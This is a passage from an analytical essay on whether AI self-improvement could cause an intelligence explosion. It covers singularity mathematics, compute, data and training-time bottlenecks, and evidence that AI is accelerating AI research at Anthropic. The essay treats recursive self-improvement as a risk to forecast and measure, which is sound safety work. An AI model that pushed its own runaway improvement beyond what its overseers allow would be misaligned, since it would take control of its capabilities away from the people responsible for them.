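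Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had found the same threshold in a smooth model where computers produce the knowledge that makes computers faster. If computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it rises with the square of knowledge, because computers become both faster and more numerous, the model reaches infinity in a finite time, which Moravec had not expected.

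The theorem is a bad guide to how large the growth will be. Ord compares two processes. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second is singular, but the first would be much more worrying to anyone living through the first two years. If both start at 1, then after four rounds, or about two years, the first has reached a number with 620 digits and the second has reached about 3. The second takes roughly a century to overtake the first, and does so only in the final moments before it becomes infinite, when its rounds take almost no time.

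### Solomonoff's four years

Ord credits Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, with a simple story of how the rounds might shrink in practice. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that half a year. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, the computers become infinitely fast after four years. Yudkowsky's 36-month sum works the same way.

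The late steps are impossible. The 27th doubling would have to take less than a second, including the time to design, manufacture and install the chips. The 57th would have to take less than a nanosecond. Light travels about 30 centimetres in that time, so a signal couldn't cross the room.

The story of runaway self-improvement has problems well before that point, because each doubling of chip performance has needed more research than the last, and thinking faster doesn't get a chip factory built any sooner.

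*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) uses a more careful model. The cost of computing at first halves every four years, and a constant yearly budget buys more and more artificial computer scientists, who make the cost fall faster. Depending on the budget, the model reaches infinity after 4.62, 11.11 or 21.51 years. The largest budget is a hundred times the smallest, but it shortens the time by a factor of less than five.

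He didn't believe in the infinity either. He thought the weakest assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper, because past progress had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor, and nobody could promise more of them. He remarked that "infinity is a bit high" and predicted at least hundredfold growth in the 11 years of his middle case.

He compared the effect of a scientific community a hundred times as large to receiving a century of discoveries, from relativity to the laser, in one year. This may overstate the effect, since a hundred times as many scientists wouldn't necessarily make discoveries a hundred times as fast. He is still a good early example of someone who expected an upheaval despite rejecting the infinity in his own equations.

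### Training runs that take months

For today's AI, the most important generation time is probably the length of a training run, which is now months. Other improvement loops take anywhere from decades (developing a successor to the most advanced chipmaking machines) to seconds (an AI agent rewriting the software it uses to plan and call tools). But Ord expects an agent that keeps rewriting this software to run out of improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same.

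Suppose the first training run takes 100 days and each later run is 10% shorter than the one before. The runs would total 1,000 days, so the theorem would allow growth to infinity in under three years. But to stay on schedule, the 101st run would have to take less than four minutes. Runs will eventually reach a minimum possible length, and singular growth will end there.

Growth from then on depends on how long that minimum is and how much each run improves A. If a run can't take less than 100 days and each one doubles A, efficiency grows about 13-fold a year, which is much faster than the roughly threefold growth of recent years but similar in kind. If the minimum is one day and each run improves A by only 5%, efficiency grows more than 50-million-fold a year. The growth rate has stopped rising in both cases, so neither leads to a singularity, but the resulting worlds would be completely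 different. It therefore matters how short a full round of AI research can become, and Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report its length.

Tom Davidson (2025) tentatively concludes in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that training time would slow an acceleration without stopping it. This is consistent with the theorem, because growth can accelerate for a long time without heading toward infinity.

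Ord's own picture has four phases. Progress is first exponential at the pace of human research, then accelerates as AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can't get much shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a far higher rate, and finally it levels off near some ceiling. This seems more realistic than a single curve, though it assumes that each round brings a constant percentage gain until the ceiling is close. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, the third phase would be slower or might not happen.

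We also can't tell from a stretch of data whether growth is heading for infinity. Suppose some measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and its growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month. It would be about 310 times its starting level after a year, but it would be finite at every date. Many people would conclude from the first three months that it was heading for infinity.

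Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. They add that such an acceleration need not last, because the strength of the feedback can change. An r above 1 today would therefore be evidence that AI progress is accelerating now, but rather weak evidence about where the acceleration ends.

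### Infinity on one scale

Even if some quantity did go to infinity, AI might not become all-powerful. Ord's example is a machine's average time between failures. An AI that makes one mistake per 100 tasks is 99% reliable, and one that makes one mistake per million tasks is 99.9999% reliable. If it stopped making mistakes altogether, the time between failures would be infinite, but its reliability would only have reached 100%, which is not physically impossible.

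METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of the length of tasks an AI can complete, behaves similarly. An AI with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of computer work in the test, but it could still be bad at things the test leaves out, such as learning new skills from a few examples.

Algorithmic efficiency has the same weakness. Unlimited efficiency would give a company as many AI researchers as it wanted, but they might not help much in fields where nobody can easily check whether an answer is good. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that efficiency could accelerate while capabilities reached a hard limit. A godlike machine therefore doesn't follow directly from an equation about efficiency.

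Switching between a linear and a logarithmic scale can't create or remove singular growth, because if a quantity reaches infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. The choice of scale can still change whether the same progress looks linear or exponential, as the chess ratings showed.

### Where the ceiling might be

The equation dA/dt = kA^p has no ceiling in it. Even when p is below 1 and progress keeps slowing down, A eventually passes every level. That comes from the simple form of the equation, so it's no evidence that real AI could improve forever. Modellers can add a ceiling K by including a term that grows as A approaches it:

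dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

When A is 1% of the ceiling K, the extra term slows growth by only 1%. At half of K it slows growth by half, and at K growth stops. Early measurements would therefore look almost the same with or without a ceiling.

A machine with limited energy must have some physical limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing one bit of information must release a small amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A computer that used the Sun's entire output could therefore erase about 10^47 bits a second. Colder computers, or ones that erase less, could do more with the same energy, but other physical limits apply to them.

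Using more stars would raise the ceiling. But nothing travels faster than light, so the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, far slower than exponential growth.

These limits are too remote to help much in predicting the next few decades. AI could level off much sooner. The best possible silicon chip may fall well short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall well short of the best possible use of that chip. Training data may also lack information that people have never written down. Ord adds that self-improvement could stall because of some limitation in the AI that started it, so two intelligence explosions might end at quite different levels.

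Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how far better software could take AI on a fixed stock of chips. They simulate progress from the point at which AI can do all AI research, and let it slow down as software nears its limits. They estimate about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall pace, which came partly from more computing power, so software would have to improve fast enough to match that pace alone.

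The ceiling is one of the most speculative parts of the estimate. Davidson and Houlden estimated it by asking various people how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become, then having others review the answers. In a reply to readers, one of the two researchers agreed it was fair to say that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulations. A wider range would leave more room for very large explosions, and presumably for small ones too. The percentages are therefore informed guesses, and the most secure part of the result is that a software explosion could be large and still end.

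That is enough to refute the strong version of the doomer claim, that self-improvement is endless. The moderate version still stands, because it only requires that AI can improve far beyond human ability. For comparison, AI went from beating the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016 to settling long-open mathematical problems in 2026. A bounded software explosion with that much progress would start from AI that could already do the work of human AI researchers.

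## Compute, data and time as rival constraints

Davidson and Houlden's bounded software explosion takes place on a fixed stock of chips. A company could run millions of AI researchers on those chips, but the researchers would have to share the chips with the experiments that test their ideas. The argument for runaway self-improvement therefore depends on its fourth premise, that no other input stops the loop early. Within AI research, the inputs most likely to do so are experimental compute (the computing power used to try out ideas), training data, and the months that a training run takes.

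### How far researchers can replace chips

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. A taxi company gains nothing by hiring a second driver for every car on the same shift, so σ between drivers and cars is zero. A household with both a gas boiler and electric heaters can switch freely between fuels, so σ between gas and electricity is very high.

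The usual formula, with K for experimental compute, L for research labour and equal weight on each, is

pace of research = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes the square root of K × L. If today's pace counts as 1 and compute stays fixed, extra researchers raise the pace as follows:

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 10,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
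| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 15 | about 30 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

With σ at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in researchers roughly doubles the pace of progress, and no number of researchers can more than double it. Any value below 1 implies a ceiling, but the ceiling could be high. If it were 30 times today's pace, a year's progress would take about 12 days. Showing that σ is below 1 therefore doesn't by itself rule out an intelligence explosion, though progress would slow again near the ceiling as ideas got harder to find.

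A σ of 1 weakens the doomer argument more than the table suggests. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of what AI companies spend on research. If σ is 1, only the remaining third of research effort grows with the AI workforce, so they divide r, the return to research effort, by three. Their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Progress would then fizzle even with no ceiling on its pace.

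The obvious reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If a company can train a given model with half the computation, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. Both inputs then grow together, and there is no reason to divide r by three. But this works only if experiments on older models still teach researchers what they need to know about newer ones. Much of the disagreement about compute is over whether they do.

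### Two answers from the same 27 observations

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Whitfill and Wu's method relies on computation having become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If its relative price falls tenfold and companies respond by using ten times as much of it per researcher, σ is 1. If they use 100 times as much, σ is 2, which indicates that they are willing to replace people with chips. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute a very weak bottleneck.

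They then allowed for the possibility that researchers need to test ideas on models close in size to the best current ones. They estimated how many such experiments a company could run by dividing its research compute by its training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

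A made-up example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of computation falls tenfold, and the largest training runs grow 1,000-fold. A full-size experiment then costs 100 times as much as before. A company that spends 100 times as much on research compute per researcher gets 1,000 times as much computation per researcher. That increase, after a tenfold price cut, implies a σ of 3. But the company can run only as many full-size experiments per researcher as before, even though the price of each has risen a hundredfold, and that implies a σ of zero.

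Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. The version based on raw compute has better data, but if it were correct, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer. The other version has a more serious weakness, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of frontier-size experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

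The one-third figure also conflicts with a later estimate from Epoch AI, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a public model, so the ratio would be nine instead of a third. If the true ratio was constant, this change wouldn't affect either estimate of σ, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was constant.

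A 90% share for experiments suggests that the companies consider them very valuable. It also means they could run few additional experiments by cutting back on final training, since moving the last 10% over would add only 11%. Chan and colleagues' figure of 20 million automated researchers assumes that all of OpenAI's chips are used to run them. If nine-tenths of those chips kept running experiments, the rest could run only two million.

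### The case that thought is not enough

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two of the critics who could find no standard doomer argument to answer, think the idea of an intelligence explosion is misleading. They worked at Epoch AI before co-founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu compared the term to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", when changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities were important as well as engines.

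Besiroglu argued that AI research has depended on hardware in the same way. Traditional software improved by about 30% a year, close to the pace of Moore's law. Progress in AI algorithms sped up when companies began to increase training compute much faster. Most of the important ideas come from laboratories with a lot of chips, and many are about using chips well. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made it possible to use more chips in parallel.

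Patel replied that two things can rise together without one causing the other, and that OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil answered that either input can be the bottleneck. A company that wastes its chips will lose to a better-run rival with fewer, but we can't infer from this how far the rival could get if its research talent grew a thousandfold while its chip supply stayed the same.

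Patel also mentioned a survey in which AI researchers guessed that with a thirtieth of their compute they would still make a third of their usual progress. In the equal-weights formula, this corresponds to a σ of about 2. But it fits a σ of 1 just as well if compute has a weight of one-third, so we can't tell from the answer whether substitution is strong or mediocre. Erdil added that researchers who imagine losing their own chips still expect to benefit from discoveries made by people who kept theirs, and nobody has observed a cut of that size across the whole industry.

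Erdil and Besiroglu expect explosive economic growth, because they think the feedback loop becomes much stronger once chips and data grow along with software. But chips come from a supply chain that spans much of the world, and the text that trained today's models took the whole economy about 30 years to produce. They expect future models to get much of their data from wide use in the same way. Besiroglu conceded that a software-only explosion would be quite likely if human-level AI arrived as early as 2027, because AI could come that soon only if software progress needed less compute than he believed.

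### Davidson's replies

Sceptics have often borrowed their values of σ from other industries. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), discusses an Epoch AI argument that used a σ of 0.7 from American manufacturing. With equal weights, this would cap software progress at about six times today's pace. Other economic estimates of the cap range from 2 to 100 times today's pace.

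Davidson doubts that these numbers apply to AI research. They often come from data in which the ratio of workers to machines varies only about twofold, while a software explosion could change that ratio by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers cleverer. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. AI researchers who think fast might reorganise their work in weeks.

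Davidson also says that plentiful labour could get more from a fixed number of chips by designing each experiment more carefully, stopping unpromising ones early, making all the code more efficient, and testing ideas on small models before extrapolating to large ones. Chan and colleagues report that, in some situations, AI systems can already beat human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. Davidson finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers couldn't raise the pace even tenfold. His best guess puts σ between 0.83 and 1, where limited compute slows progress only modestly at first. With 100 times the researchers, the table shows progress speeding up 6-fold at the bottom of this range and 10-fold at the top, but with 10,000 times it shows 15-fold and 100-fold.

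This guess rests partly on what Davidson finds plausible, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. Although he argues against the bottleneck, he put the chance of a software explosion at only 10–40%. He defined such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware.

His best evidence is that algorithmic progress didn't slow over the previous decade, even though the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips and so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. If those experiments were essential, progress should have slowed. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argued similarly that the ratio of labour to compute had changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson agreed that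 this counts against a simple model with a low σ, but found it less persuasive against a model based on near-frontier experiments.

However, some of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from bigger training runs. That would weaken the historical argument, which depends on the assumption that researchers' new ideas produced the progress.

### Algorithms that work only at scale

An influential study estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the source of this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same performance.

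Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computation by a factor of only 7.9. Including published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, such as better data, raises that to about 76, which still leaves most of the factor of 22,000 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues found much of the saving in computation when they varied the size of the models. Before the transformer, the standard design for language models was the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. A modern transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a low level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to the training budgets of 2023, they attribute a 352-fold saving to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. A better rule for dividing computation between model size and data, which also helps more at large scale, multiplies that saving by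 3.7. All the other improvements they include multiply it by only 2.6, for a total of about 3,360.

On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that depend on size account for 88% of that total. Someone still training models on a tiny budget would have gained perhaps 20-fold from better algorithms in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain expected from Moore's law over the same period.

The study extrapolates a long way. Its largest transformer had 29 million parameters (the adjustable settings of a neural network), far fewer than any leading model of 2023. LSTMs might also have scaled better if anyone had spent years tuning them. And the study stops in 2023, before the reinforcement learning that produced today's reasoning models. The exact factor of 352 therefore deserves little trust, but the experiments directly showed that the gain grew with size.

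If most algorithmic progress depends on ever larger training runs, a company with a fixed stock of chips can't expect that progress to continue at the historical rate. Small experiments are also less informative than Davidson hopes, because an idea that would greatly improve a large model may show little benefit in a small one. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) similarly found that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate.

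Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests in a brief aside that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve r, lowering Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to between 0.6 and 0.95, and the essay accepts that this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion".

One possible reply, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers found algorithms that suit large budgets because budgets kept growing, so they had little reason to look for others. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as academics already do. This could be right, but for more than a decade academics have had small budgets and good reason to look for such algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain at small scale was still less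 than 100-fold.

### An experiment that could measure σ

Ho and Whitfill suggested an experiment that would randomise only computing budgets. Cunningham and colleagues would have AI companies also randomise the amount of labour on each research team. Since human researchers are expensive, a company could use AI agents instead. The cheapest substitute for an experiment is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

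AI agents would also help with a problem that Besiroglu raised with Patel. Companies rarely run teams with a very lopsided mix of labour and compute, and it is hard to estimate σ from a slight imbalance. With agents, a company could keep experimental compute fixed and give one team ten times the usual labour and another a hundred times. In the table, raising labour from ten times to a hundred times the usual amount multiplies the pace by 1.1 if σ is 0.5, by about 3 if it is 1, and by 7 if it is 2. Differences this large should be visible even in noisy results.

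Another team would need a hundred times as much labour and a hundred times as much compute. Without that team, the company couldn't tell whether extra agents had run short of chips or duplicated one another's work. The company would also have to retest the winning ideas in a training run near the size of its best model, because improvements found at small scale may disappear at larger scale. Ho and Whitfill point out that very few organisations can afford such a test. According to Besiroglu, some laboratories already give their training teams different amounts of compute and staff, but as of 2025 none had published the results.

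### Is algorithmic progress really data progress?

Better training data also reduces the computation needed for a given level of ability, so the usual measure of algorithmic progress includes gains from data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues from experience in the field that data accounts for a large part of the progress credited to algorithms. Millidge names few recent algorithmic changes that had a massive impact. The main one is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and even that depends heavily on having the right tasks.

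Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly known recipe for building a language model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, while switching recipes between the same years cut it by a factor of 3.7.

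This can be reconciled with Gundlach and colleagues, who credit the transformer with most of the progress. Patel and Han started from 2019, when the transformer was already standard, and their models were too small to reveal gains that appear only at scale. In both studies, changes to the model itself saved little computation at small scale. Patel and Han add that such changes may have been valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible. They also suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from almost everything.

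If most past progress came from better data, it is also a poor guide to an AI-driven explosion because much of the gain came from filtering the internet more cleverly, and a company can't keep doing that to a fixed amount of text. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028. But choosing better data is the kind of research that AI agents can do well, a point Patel and Han attribute to Ryan Greenblatt. An agent can train small models on different selections of text and see which model performs best.

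### Data better than any human could write

AI companies now pay experts to demonstrate their work. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. This teaches AI skills that people already have, so once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce its own examples.

Models can learn from their own attempts when the results can be checked, as they already do in mathematics and programming. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. AI research also has many tasks with checkable results. For example, an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster.

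Forethought accepts that progress would slow once AI had exhausted human examples, but argues that progress could still accelerate. If successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months, and making good data adds 50% to each, they would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Each would still take half as long as the one before.

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the extra burden staying the same at each step. If the need for better data multiplied the length of the first step by 2, the next by 4 and the one after by 8, every step would take 24 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought gives reasons to expect a roughly constant burden but has no measurements of it.

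AI systems doing research would also be less familiar with their own inventions than with human ones. Current models can work with the transformer because their training data includes a vast number of explanations, examples and programs that use it. When AI invents a replacement, none of this material will exist yet. People can often learn a new method from one good paper, but current models can't, so an AI might match human researchers on existing methods and then fall behind them on new ones. It could generate its own explanations and practice problems, but that would take compute and time.

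### Learning about the world from a data centre

In most jobs, the work can't be checked automatically. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI becomes good at what it can practise, and that the material for practising most things doesn't exist. Programming is an exception because programs are text, and people have put a huge number of them online. For most other work, the internet has only descriptions of the work and advice about it. Reed compares training on these to teaching AlphaZero chess from commentary instead of games.

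On this view, even an AI that learns efficiently would be stuck, because it would have nothing to learn from. Simulations wouldn't supply the missing data. An AI that doesn't understand a task can't tell whether its simulation of the task is any good, and some facts, such as what customers will buy, don't exist until somebody offers them a product. Relying on artificial tests is risky even in programming. Reed reports that the maintainers of the software in a popular coding benchmark would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

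Forethought replies that this confuses a trained model with the method that trained it. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but the same learning method produced champions at both. Similarly, people use a learning ability that evolved for hunting and gathering to study string theory. An automated laboratory could therefore develop a method that learns as efficiently as people do, and then within a few months gather enough real-world experience for most jobs.

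Supporters of this reply often point out that a teenager needs only about 20 hours to learn to drive, as the news site Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* recounts. The comparison somewhat understates the teenager's learning, since the teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects and people move. The example proves that efficient learning is physically possible, but it doesn't show that AI could discover the method inside a data centre. Reed doubts that AI researchers could choose between candidate methods without a wide range of real problems to test them on.

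This objection applies less to AI research than to other work. An AI company can watch its systems do real research every day, see where they fail and build training tasks to match. Even so, Transformer reports that Reed thinks much of the necessary skill is in researchers' heads and would take months or years to record. The head of a company that builds training environments also told the site that the supply of suitable experts limits how fast the company can work. A shortage of data still seems more likely to keep an AI narrow than to stop it from improving at AI research, though it could do some of both. The supporters expect broad superhuman ability within months of automated research, while the sceptics think it could take 5 or 20 years.

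### Waiting for the training run

An AI company with enough chips and data still has to wait months for its next model to train. Better algorithms are the most direct way to shorten the wait. Eth and Davidson note that algorithmic improvements have made both training runs and experiments more efficient, so each round of training and experiments could be shorter than the last.

But the company can't use the same efficiency gain both to shorten training and to improve the model. Suppose a run takes 90 days and efficiency has doubled since the last one. On the same chips, the company could train an equally good model in 45 days, or train for the full 90 days and get the benefit of twice the computation. If it split the gain evenly, the run would take 64 days and get the benefit of 1.4 times the computation. Estimates of r normally count the whole gain as an improvement in AI, so they are too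 high for a company that also needs to speed up its training.

Chan and colleagues also mention the option of continuing to improve one model after its main training run instead of starting again. This has already worked well, since many of the gains in the two years before September 2026 came from reinforcement learning, which companies usually apply at that stage. Nobody knows how far it can go before the underlying model needs replacing. New designs are harder to speed up this way, because researchers have to train a model from scratch to test one. If the design's advantage appears only at large scale, the test also requires a large share of the company's chips, and adding more AI researchers won't reveal whether the design works before the test finishes.

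## How much of AI research does AI do now?

Shortages of chips, data and time matter to an AI workforce only if AI can do research, which is the argument's second premise. A 2025 METR experiment gave evidence against that premise. METR randomly decided which tasks open-source programmers could use AI for, and found that AI slowed them down by about 20%, although they believed it had sped them up by about 20%. That result is out of date for current tools. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reports that when METR tried to measure the effect again, the programmers were so reluctant to work without AI that a randomised trial was impossible. But the programmers' mistake about their own speed is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

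### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose estimate led forecasters to bring their dates forward in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

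The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other analyses of the same benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of the tests.

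The apparent acceleration also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. Once internal models are included, a jump alone does not fit. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong post that redraws METR's chart, finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. If dprkay is right, the lasting acceleration is smaller than the headline figure, because part of the gain was a one-time jump.

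Readers can't check the rest of the evidence. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed more than half of what METR found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but METR depends on AI companies for access. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

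Anthropic's own figures were similar, and the company doesn't seem to have exaggerated them. In a public report in August, it put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

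### AI's share of the speed-up

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation.

That leaves the computing power Anthropic uses for research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

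software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI triples the effective labour and the company also triples its research compute, software progress goes three times as fast. The extra labour alone would have made it only 1.8 times as fast, which accounts for less than half of the increase. Tadepalli reaches a similar result for Anthropic, with AI's share below 50%.

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But Tadepalli's explanation requires research compute to have grown faster than it used to, because steady growth can't explain a change of pace. Total spending doesn't show whether that happened. METR also couldn't verify how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, because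 the company dropped that planned check midway through.

AI arguably deserves credit for the extra chips too, since its usefulness is the reason for buying them. That is a fair explanation of why Anthropic sped up, but it doesn't support the claim that self-improvement could continue on a fixed stock of chips.

### How much faster are the researchers?

Doubling the pace of progress requires more than doubling the speed of the researchers, because they are only one of the inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The estimate has three steps:

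1. Ability improves through better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to supply half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experimental compute. If they matter equally and compute stays on its old trend, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.
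3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After months at the new pace, the necessary speed-up in labour may be about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the second step squares any error in the first, and Cotra accepts that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

Kwa estimated a much lower requirement in July. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, their total output would be multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. How well extra code can replace other work barely affects this estimate, but allowing for AI writing longer code for the same job lowers it to around two.

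Kwa calculates from Greenblatt's formula that making researchers 3.5 times as fast would double the overall pace of research. That speedup is about a third of Cotra's figure, partly because Kwa leaves out the third step, which accounts for the ideas already used up. So even if METR is right that progress has doubled, we don't know whether researchers are working three or ten times as fast.

Surveys don't settle the question. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of the work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. People may be using AI to do tasks quickly that they wouldn't otherwise have done at all. Kwa mentions colleagues who redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. A separate review by METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report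 provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

### The work that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track the share of AI research and development that AI leads, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the company's compute goes. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of this research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

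The rise is more informative than the level, because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate and "leads" still means working under human supervision. The share of work Claude leads also doesn't translate directly into speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude leads mostly minor jobs.

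A calculation by Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extends the trend and suggests that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and could come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. But the trend is consistent both with AI taking over all of the research and with it getting stuck at, say, 90%. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

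Choosing which experiments to run is one place where AI might get stuck. In an April passage that Kwa quotes, Anthropic said the acceleration was mainly in engineering, not in research judgement. That assessment came four months before the 26% estimate and may already be out of date.

All this is getting harder to measure as the models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude this from METR's own tests of public models.

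### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

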